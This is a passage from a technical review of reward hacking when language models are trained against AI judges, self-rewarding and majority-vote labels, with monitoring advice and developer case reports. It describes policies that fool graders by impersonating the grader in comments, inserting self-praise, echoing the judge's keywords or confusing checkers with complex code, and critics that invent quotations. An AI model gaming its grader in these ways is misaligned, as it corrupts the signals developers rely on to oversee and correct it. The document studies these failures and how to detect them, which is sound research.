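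The flat accuracy is less surprising given that accuracy rose by only 3 points even when Zhou rewarded exact matches with the true answer. This training was therefore too short or too restricted to teach the model much mathematics. The judge's acceptance rate is stronger evidence, because it rose by 14 points when the judge supplied the reward and barely changed when true answers did.

Zhou also gives a bound on the gap between acceptance and accuracy. If *a* is accuracy, *t* the judge's true-positive rate and *f* its false-positive rate, then

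$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{a\,t + (1-a)f}_{\text{share accepted}} - a \;=\; (1-a)f - a(1-t) \;\le\; 1-a$$

No grader can accept more than 100 percent of answers, which limits how far the share it accepts can exceed the share that are correct. This gap can reach 79.1 points when accuracy is 20.9 percent, but only 16.4 points when accuracy is 83.6 percent. The limit shows how much a policy could fool its grader, but not whether it will. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions where the model started at 89.3 percent accuracy, the judge ended up accepting slightly fewer answers than were correct.

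Models that had no part in the training also accepted the new errors. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |

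Even a strict ensemble, which accepts an answer only when judges from three model families all do, passed 55 percent of the wrong answers. Averaged over the three runs, it passed 65 percent. It had already passed about 44 percent before training, so training caused only part of this weakness. When the ensemble was used as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent, and the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56 to 85 percent.

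When Gemma-3-12B was both policy and judge, acceptance rose sharply in three of five runs and stayed roughly level in the other two.

### Making the judge answer first

According to Zhou, a judge that sees an answer before working out its own rates how plausible that answer looks. When told to recompute the solution, the judge still accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers. It accepted 1.2 percent when it had to write down its own answer first and could pass only candidates that matched it. Hiding the candidate from the judge altogether worked about as well, and the judge still accepted 97 percent of right answers.

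If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the candidate, a wrong candidate passes only when the judge makes the same mistake, so the false-positive rate can't exceed the judge's own error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93 percent of the problems when it worked alone, so its false-positive rate could be at most 7 percent. Zhou then used the version that hid the candidate from the judge as the training reward. In three runs the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy didn't improve.

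Having the judge answer first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. In a test without any training, Zhou also had judges pick the best of 16 candidate programs. Answering first reduced the gap between acceptance and correctness from 37.8 to 22.7 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 58.8 to 63.7 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The method also requires answers that a program can match, so it can't be used for essays or advice.

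The judge also needs more room to reason than the policy. Both were Qwen3-4B, but the policy solved 20 percent of the problems and the judge 93 percent, because the policy had to answer without reasoning. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge could write 256 tokens, while the model that solved the problems first could write 2,048 with its reasoning mode on, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning rather than from answering first.

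If the judge had no such advantage and solved problems exactly as the policy does, an answer that the policy gives 40 percent of the time would match the judge's answer 40 percent of the time, so the remedy would reward answers for being common.

### What majority voting rewards

Many self-rewarding methods reward common answers directly. The model answers a question many times, the most common final answer becomes the label, and every answer that matches it earns 1. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what this does to a single question. If *p* is the share of the majority answer and *w* the strength of the training step, a fully optimized step gives

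$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{w}}{p\,e^{w} + 1 - p}$$

This is the exponential model of training from earlier, with an acceptance rate of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest. The majority answer's share always grows, and the formula doesn't depend on which answer is right.

Suppose a model gives answer A 40 percent of the time, B 35 percent and C 25 percent, and B is correct.

| Total weight | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
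|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.99 while accuracy falls from 35 percent to less than 1 percent. If A were correct, the same rise in reward would mean the training had gone very well.

The formula assumes that A wins every vote. In a group of eight samples, A wins only about 47 percent of the time, B wins 36 percent and C 17 percent, with ties broken at random. A few lucky early votes could put B ahead. But once A has a share of 64 percent, it wins about nine votes in ten, and B has little chance of recovering.

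He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 math problems, one at a time, rewarding the model for confidence in its answer. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

A developer can slow the concentration by adding a bonus for rare answers. Suppose an answer that appears *k* times in a group of eight gets an extra reward of *c* log(8/*k*). If seven samples are A and one is B, each A gets 1 + *c* log(8/7) and the B gets *c* log 8. The B gets more if *c* log 7 is greater than 1, so *c* must be above about 0.51 to stop A from becoming the only answer.

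Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, derive this threshold and find that language models trained on MATH-500 problems behaved accordingly. With *c* at 0.6, 71.0 percent of the problems had at least one correct answer among 32 samples, compared with 56.1 percent without the bonus. But single-sample accuracy was 36.5 percent, compared with 48.1 percent without it. They also prove that, for a question in isolation, a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes their order, so it can keep B among the samples for a better grader to find but can't move B ahead of A.

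### How other questions change the outcome

In real training, one set of parameters answers thousands of questions, so what the model learns from the other questions can correct its answer to question B. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that at the batch sizes they measured, a question's own contribution to an update explains less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answer to it. The rest comes from the other questions in the batch.

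The researchers compared updates from majority labels with updates from true labels on five models. After correction for sampling noise, the updates pointed in the same direction within the margin of error. Wrong majorities were wrong in different ways on different questions, so their effects largely canceled, while correct answers pushed the model in a common direction. Reversing about 20 percent of the true labels at random didn't change the update's direction, but reversing the same share by a rule based on length lowered its cosine similarity with the correct update to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction. Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments had shown the same difference between scattered errors and errors that many problems share.

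Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard problems kept out of training. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance differences between samples would produce. Training on true labels still worked better, raising the majority answer's accuracy on all of MATH-500 from 74.7 to 84.5 percent, compared with 77.2 percent for training on votes.

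Longer training runs give worse results. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems, using majority votes among its own answers as labels. The model at first did as well as one trained on true labels, but then its accuracy fell while its answers kept agreeing more with each other. The most stable settings they found only delayed this collapse to around step 1,000. Within 600 steps, the model collapsed when trained on 512 or more problems, but not on 32 or 128. Training on 32 problems improved its scores on two math competitions even when the problems were chosen so that nearly all the majority answers were wrong. He and colleagues suggest that training on a few problems changes the model too little to damage its general reasoning.

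*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to problems influencing one another. In its simulations, collapse begins abruptly once enough problems are linked, and models that start out confident never collapse. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to everything, such as "0" to every math problem, and that answer wins every vote. The errors are then no longer scattered, so they add up instead of canceling.

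Wilson and colleagues' 20-step runs were probably too short to reach this stage, but the team found that errors from successive updates accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would. Shared parameters may therefore correct some wrong majorities early in a run and later spread one wrong answer across all the questions. No experiment has tracked both effects in the same run.

### A guarantee of confidence

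Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a more optimistic theory. In their analysis, an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives it. In each round the model samples *n* pairs of answers and moves toward the more probable ones, with a penalty for drifting too far. They make four assumptions:

- The model can represent the ideal result of each round.
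- On every prompt and in every round, the model's most likely answer has at least some minimum probability *c*.
- That answer leads the runner-up by at least γ in log-probability.
- The penalty is weak, at most on the order of 1/√*n*.

After *T* rounds, the share of prompts on which the model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is then, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

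$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \bigl(1+\sqrt{nc}\bigr)^{-1/2}$$

Here κ₀ is the average of 1 divided by the starting model's top probability, so it is large when the model starts out unsure. The term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues also prove that a single round can fail when the model starts out very unsure. Together, these results explain why repeating the process helps.

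But the inequality guarantees only that the model becomes confident, not that its top answer is correct or that people prefer it. In the example with shares of 40, 35 and 25 percent, suppose that each answer has only one wording. With a penalty strength of 1, an ideal round squares the three probabilities and rescales them to 46, 36 and 18 percent. After five rounds the model has become confident, as the theorem guarantees, but it gives 98.6 percent probability to A, which is the wrong answer.

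The bound is also very weak for long answers. If each of 200 tokens in the most likely answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. The first term in the parentheses is then about 38,000/√*n*, so *n* would have to be at least in the hundreds of millions for the bound to rule anything out.

The theorem assumes the reward is an answer's log-probability, but Zhou's reward was a judge's verdict on the answer, so Zhou's results don't contradict it. Zhou also didn't measure the minimum probability or the margin, so we don't know whether those assumptions held. Even if every assumption had held, a model could be confident and wrong 80 percent of the time without contradicting the theorem. The loops in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also used written judgments, so the theorem doesn't explain their gains either.

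### When a model's verdict adds information

A model can correct its answers by grading them only if its grades depend on something besides how likely it was to give those answers. The table shows the same question again with three different rewards, at a total weight of 5.

| Reward | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 99% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
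| A check that accepts B 80% of the time, A and C 30% | 8% | 87% | 5% |
| A check that accepts A 90% of the time, B 80%, C 30% | 64% | 34% | 2% |

The first check makes many mistakes, but they don't favor A, so B wins easily. The second recognizes B just as well but rates A slightly higher, as Zhou's judge did with many wrong answers.

Checks of the first sort are most likely where checking is easier than solving. In the number puzzle Countdown, for example, a player might have to make 46 from 3, 7 and 25. Finding 25 + 7 × 3 takes searching, while checking it takes one multiplication and one addition. He et al. trained two small Qwen3 models on 4,000 such puzzles, using each model's own checks as its reward. Both models solved more new puzzles than when trained with a reward for confidence. Around step 200, the 1.7-billion-parameter model began to exploit its own checks, which became less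 accurate. Their accuracy then recovered, and the model's true score kept rising.

The loop still depended on how well the model could check its own answers. The base version of the smaller model learned from only one of two differently worded checking prompts. The version trained to follow instructions learned from both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60 percent to more than 80 percent.

A model can also get new information from more reasoning, as Zhou's judge did, or from how it reached an answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) rewards answers that the model's intermediate steps point to, because the study found this pattern more often in correct solutions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 51.2 percent on MATH-500 with this reward and 51.8 percent with true labels. But a model that has learned a wrong method can follow it just as consistently, so the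 reward helps only as long as the pattern is more common in correct solutions.

Self-grading could add information about some flaws in open-ended writing but not others. When rereading a story, a model might detect an error that it missed while writing, such as a character who dies in the second chapter and speaks in the fifth. But when it judges whether the story is moving, it relies almost entirely on the same preferences that shaped the story.

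## Monitoring the run, and what developers have reported

Reward may rise because the policy's answers are improving or because the grader is accepting more errors. Moya and colleagues proved that the grader's verdicts alone can't reliably distinguish the two. A developer therefore needs a measurement independent of the grader while the policy trains, and should decide in advance which results would stop the run.

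### What to record

Four records cover most of what a developer needs:

1. the grader's average reward, or the share of answers it accepts
2. accuracy on held-out questions, according to reference answers, people or stronger models
3. the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts
4. a sample of answers for people to read, including those with the highest rewards and those that the grader accepted but the outside check rejected

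If the first two records cover the same answers, they give a minimum for the number of wrong answers the grader accepted. For example, if the grader accepts 80 percent of answers and 50 percent are right, at least 30 percent of all answers are wrong but accepted.

| Grader's acceptance | Checked accuracy | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The answers are improving, perhaps with some exploitation | Continue and watch the gap |
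| Rises | Stays level | The policy is learning to persuade the grader, or the outside check misses the improvement | Pause and read newly accepted answers |
| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking | Stop, repair the grader and return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Stays level or falls | Falls suddenly | The policy has broken down or changed its answer format | Test whether the outside check can still read the answers |

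Small samples make these patterns hard to see. If a policy gets a third of 200 questions right, the standard error is about 3.3 percentage points, so a drop of 3 or 4 points between two checks may be due to chance. With 1,000 questions per checkpoint, the number Huang and colleagues used, the standard error is about 1.5 points. Waiting for a drop to appear in two checks in a row also reduces false alarms, but it requires some extra training.

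The questions used to choose a checkpoint should not also be used to report the final result, because the highest score among 20 checkpoints is partly due to luck. Moya and colleagues monitored their runs on 8 fixed prompts and used 32 others for the final results.

Some records that are easier to collect can give an early warning, such as answer length, the frequency of unusual phrases, and counts of any pattern an exposure audit flagged before training.

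### Acceptance up, accuracy down

Wang's experiments with grade-school math show what reward hacking looks like in these records. In one experiment, a policy with half a billion parameters trained against a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 grader. By step 150, the grader accepted 91 percent of the policy's answers to 200 held-out problems, up from 57 percent at the start, while the policy's accuracy had fallen from 33 to 25 percent. At least 24 of every 100 answers were wrong but accepted at the start. By step 150, at least 66 were, so nearly three quarters of the answers that the grader accepted were wrong.

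Accuracy on the training problems, by contrast, rose from 24 to 39 percent in about the first 40 steps. The training answers were random samples from the policy, whereas the held-out answers used the most probable token at each step. When Wang tested both kinds of answer on the held-out problems after 50 steps, random samples had improved by 13 points and most-probable answers by only 0.4. The policy had mostly learned to give its preferred answers more consistently and hadn't learned much mathematics. A developer should therefore track accuracy with a fixed sampling method, preferably the one that users will get.

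Wang also trained the policies with true answers as the reward. The larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (95 percent interval 1.3 to 9.6). The smaller one gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9). The smaller policy may not have improved even with a perfect grader, so we can't blame the grader for its failure to improve. But the grader may have contributed to its drop. On the 200 problems that Wang tracked, the smaller policy ended at 32 percent when trained on true answers and at 25 percent with the 3-billion-parameter grader. That comparison is rough, because the control had only two runs.

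The table shows the smaller policy's results with each grader. AUROC here measures how well the grader distinguished right answers from wrong ones before training began.

| Grader | AUROC | Acceptance, start → step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 (33% at start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 30% |
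| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 9% |
| True answers | – | – | 32% |

Better graders led to shallower hacking, meaning they came to accept a smaller share of the wrong answers they would originally have rejected. Across the 12 combinations of policy and grader, the rank correlation between AUROC and depth was −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14. That interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the combinations were independent, although many share a policy or a grader. AUROC was less strongly correlated with when hacking began, at 0.51 with an interval that includes zero.

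Twelve combinations are also too few for finding a better predictor. Wang screened eight candidates on the first eight combinations and selected one that had a correlation of 0.95 with depth, compared with 0.76 for AUROC. When Wang tried it on three new graders, it put one pair in the wrong order, while AUROC ordered all three correctly. AUROC's result is weak evidence too, since a random predictor would order three graders correctly one time in six.

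A more important limit is that all these graders were frozen general-purpose models, with no training for the task, that gave a one-word verdict without reasoning. The link between accuracy and resistance may not hold for trained graders, as Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned grader showed.

Wang's records also show why the outside check needs verification too. In a sample of 300 accepted answers that the program had marked wrong, 17 were right. One policy put the expected marker before its final answer in at least 73 percent of responses early on, and in at most 2 percent after step 50. Wang's program could read answers without the marker, but one that required it would have falsely reported a collapse in accuracy.

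### When the rubric is incomplete

For open-ended questions, no program can supply the outside measurement, so Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of stronger models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the grader marked as met. The grader was either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or gpt-oss-120b (strong). The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers but played no part in training.

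Before training, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel's majority on 17 percent of the medical criteria and 24 percent of the science criteria. For gpt-oss-120b, the figure was 8 percent on both.

Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria the grader had just begun to credit that all three panel members rejected. They call this share the *exploitation rate*.

| Grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
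|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The 26-point rise in the rate is better evidence of hacking than its level. A noisy grader will wrongly credit some new criteria at every check, even if the policy doesn't change, but that noise wouldn't make the rate climb by this much.

Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, support the panel's findings. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. Both graders credited a criterion when the answer met only part of it, merely implied the required content, or covered a related topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. The grader's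 own reward was highest at or near the end of every run, so stopping the weak-grader run at step 200 would have required an outside signal.

Querying three frontier models for every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no other model. They show the policy the rubric and let it write an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. They then compare how probable the policy finds each token of that answer with and without the rubric in view:

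$$\Delta = \text{average of } \frac{1}{\text{length}(y)}\,\Bigl[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\Bigr]$$

If the average log-probability per token is −0.90 with the rubric and −1.05 without it, Δ is −0.15. Δ approaches zero as the policy's writing without the rubric becomes more like its writing with it. The researchers call Δ the *self-internalization gap*.

In all four main runs, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. With the weak grader, Δ stopped improving mid-run while the training reward kept rising. A developer could therefore treat a stalled Δ with a rising reward as a reason to stop the run. However, each setting was run only once, and any two curves that climb early and then level off will correlate strongly.

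The signal also depends on the rubric, which was part of the problem. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics. When the same models judged overall quality without rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

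A likely explanation is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent to things it should avoid, such as errors. Training raised the share of criteria met from 27.6 to 42.5 percent for the first kind and lowered it from 51.6 to 49.6 percent for the second. Multiplying these changes by the weights gives a gain of about 13.4 points and a loss of about 0.2, so the policy could make many more errors and still score higher if longer answers met more criteria.

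The stronger grader reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science questions. But even a grader that applies an incomplete rubric perfectly can't penalize faults the rubric omits. Δ kept improving to the end of the strong-grader runs, so it didn't reveal the remaining loss either. The most useful extra record here is a regular comparison with the original model by judges who don't see the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly by changing the rubrics and training again.

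### Training a critic to help the grader

Monitoring only helps a developer decide when to stop. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to keep a weak grader reliable for longer by giving it an opponent's objections. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The grader, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed frozen and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself.

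In the debate version, one copy of the policy writes a solution and another writes a short critique. The grader reads both and judges eight times whether the final answer is right. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight verdicts favor the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Both roles train the same parameters. The true answers served only to measure the results.

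Without a critic, the solver's reward rose while its accuracy peaked early and then fell, and the grader's verdicts became steadily less correlated with the truth. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the grader or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions by 30 percent of the way through training, and in almost all by 60 percent. Liu and colleagues' Llama policy had used a similar trick. Meanwhile, the grader's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, which a developer could have noticed without knowing the correct answers.

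With a critic, the grader's verdicts kept roughly their initial reliability for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Grader alone | 72.6% |
| Grader with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The gain of 2.1 points closes 45 percent of the gap between training with the grader alone and training with true answers. Stability matters more in practice, because a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

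Part of the stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the policy changed less per step. Slower training can't easily explain all of the stability, since accuracy leveled off about 40 percent of the way through the run and the solver didn't start using impersonation afterward. Training the solver alone at the lower learning rate would show how much of the effect comes from the critic.

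The critic also learned to exploit the grader. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the grader favored long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably the default outcome of debate training. They restored the balance by penalizing critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, although a short critique may not be able to explain a subtle error. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, but they soon stopped because they received a reward only for objections that the grader accepted.

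When the researchers weakened the grader by turning off its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made the grader more reliable and the solver more accurate. Unlike in RLAC, no outside validator checks the objections, so only the weak grader decides whether they are sound.

Two simpler remedies failed. Having the grader compare two solutions led to faster hacking than having it judge one, and requiring numbered steps lowered the peak. A frozen critic was no better than none. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training raised accuracy, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. So the benefit seems to depend on the details of the game. Nobody knows yet whether it extends to questions without a definite answer, where a persuasive critique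 is harder to tell from a sound one.

### Developers' reports of hacked judges

Developers of large models have reported the same problems, usually in a paragraph and seldom with figures. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents models that simulate software environments by predicting, for example, what a terminal will show after a command. A language-model judge scored each prediction on five qualities. The policy learned to add claims that an operation had succeeded with every field filled in correctly, and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both habits raised its score without making the simulation more accurate.

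The Qwen team made three changes:

- A program that checks correctness supplied part of the reward, with the judge's score and the program's verdict weighted 9 to 1.
- The judge's instructions separated content that has one correct form from content that can vary. The judge compared the first kind with the real output, so praise inserted there earned nothing.
- A parser passed only the predicted output to the judge and withheld the policy's reasoning.

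The third change can't remove praise from inside the prediction, but the first two help there. The team doesn't report how common self-praise was before or after the changes, so we can't tell which ones mattered.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, describes a similar case. An agent trained with the benchmark's checker as its reward learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions, which confused the language model inside the checker into accepting them. Adding a general check on style stopped this.

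In both cases, a policy exploited a judge, and neither account describes any training of that judge. The cases show reward hacking at a single level, but they don't show an error passing from labels into a trained grader.

### Trained graders in production models

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a generative grader that the Chinese company MiniMax trained for tasks that rules can't check. The grader preferred longer answers regardless of the quality of their reasoning. The developers varied the lengths and sources of the training examples, added adversarial examples and changed the grader's design, but these measures often failed to keep the bias from returning during reinforcement learning. Tests on fixed answers often failed to predict whether it would return.

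MiniMax's developers therefore monitored answer length during the run. If answers grew longer and earned more reward without solving more tasks, they recalibrated the grader immediately. Developers can write down a stopping rule like this in advance, although MiniMax gives neither the threshold nor the number of times the rule was triggered. MiniMax also doesn't say whether it trained the grader by reinforcement learning, or whether the grader's preference for length came from the labels.

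ByteDance used reinforcement learning to train a grader for *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025). The grader reasons about whether an answer is equivalent to a reference answer, and ByteDance trained it on this task alongside other mathematical tasks. On 456 hand-labeled cases, it was right 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 82.7 percent for an earlier grader that didn't reason. The gap would be smaller in ordinary use, because ByteDance picked the cases from those that the earlier grader handled inconsistently. On the training examples, both graders were more than 98 percent accurate.

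ByteDance also says that detailed reasoning makes the grader harder to hack, but it reports no measurement of hacking. Reasoning did not protect Huang and colleagues' grader from being hacked.

NVIDIA's reports on its Nemotron 3 models describe the full two-level pipeline most clearly. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO to judge pairs of answers. The labels were mostly human preferences, with some synthetic safety data. The grader gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, then a ranking from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). With hats marking the grader's numbers, its reward is

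$$R = -10\,I_{\text{bad format}} - |\hat h_1 - h_1| - |\hat h_2 - h_2| - |\hat r - r|$$

If the labels are 4, 2 and a ranking of 2, a grader that answers 5, 2 and 1 gets −2.

The grader then supplied the reward for the policy. With 16 answers per prompt, comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA compared each answer only with the next one in a circle, which takes 16. Each pair was judged in both orders to reduce position bias. An answer's reward is the average of its scores. When two answers tie, their scores are adjusted using the ranking. For example, two answers scored 4 with a ranking of 2 become 5.5 and 2.5. That 3-point gap is larger than the 1-point gap between answers scored 4 and 3, so an error in the ranking can have a large effect on a tied pair.

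During this training, the policy's responses quickly grew longer. NVIDIA argues that this wasn't reward hacking, because most of the growth was in the reasoning, which the grader never saw. The grader couldn't have rewarded long reasoning directly, but longer reasoning could still help a policy find answers that the grader overrates, and response length alone can't show whether that happened. NVIDIA added a bonus for responses shorter than others to the same prompt, which cut verbosity by 30 percent without lowering accuracy.

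Training for the later models relied more heavily on such graders. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a grader that also follows written principles, which let NVIDIA steer the policy's behavior on topics such as safety. NVIDIA used this grader throughout the main reinforcement learning stage and again in a separate final stage.

In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA reports that policies exploit their reward models more as they become larger and more capable, particularly when the reward model is weaker than the policy. Reasoning graders reduced the problem, but "substantial failure cases still remain". NVIDIA therefore built a grader from the Ultra model itself and trained it on more data. After each round of policy training, NVIDIA looked for weaknesses on internal chat benchmarks and collected data to correct them. Its account agrees with the experiments in which policies took longer to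 exploit more capable graders, but NVIDIA gives no hacking rates for either grader.

*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), an overview of the model family, states that training on all task types at once was less prone to reward hacking than training on them in stages. That would make sense if an exploit that works on one task gets no reward on the others, as in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments. The overview presents no measurement of this.

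These models go through enough training stages for errors to accumulate. The policy trained against the Ultra grader served as a teacher, and the final model learned to match its token probabilities on chat prompts. A habit that the grader wrongly rewarded could therefore reach the final model even if the grader never judged that model's answers. NVIDIA doesn't report tracing an error along this route. To document compounding, a developer would have to measure the same error in the labels, the grader's verdicts and the policy's answers, and none of these reports includes those measurements.

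### A quirk that spread into later models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of a rewarded error moving between stages. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent. It rose again with GPT-5.4, especially among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its uses of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as common there as elsewhere.

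OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words. The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without them.

The habit could also spread through supervised training, because OpenAI reused outputs from reinforcement learning as examples. It found many goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to avoid the words when the model runs in Codex, its coding tool.

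This is evidence that a reward's error can outlast the reward and reach a later model. It doesn't show that training a grader by reinforcement learning made the error worse, because OpenAI doesn't say how it produced the Nerdy reward. OpenAI also doesn't report training a model without the affected examples, so it's unknown how much of the increase came from reused data.

The investigation began because users complained that the model was overfamiliar, though no test score had dropped and no training metric had spiked. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked for the word to be added to the check.
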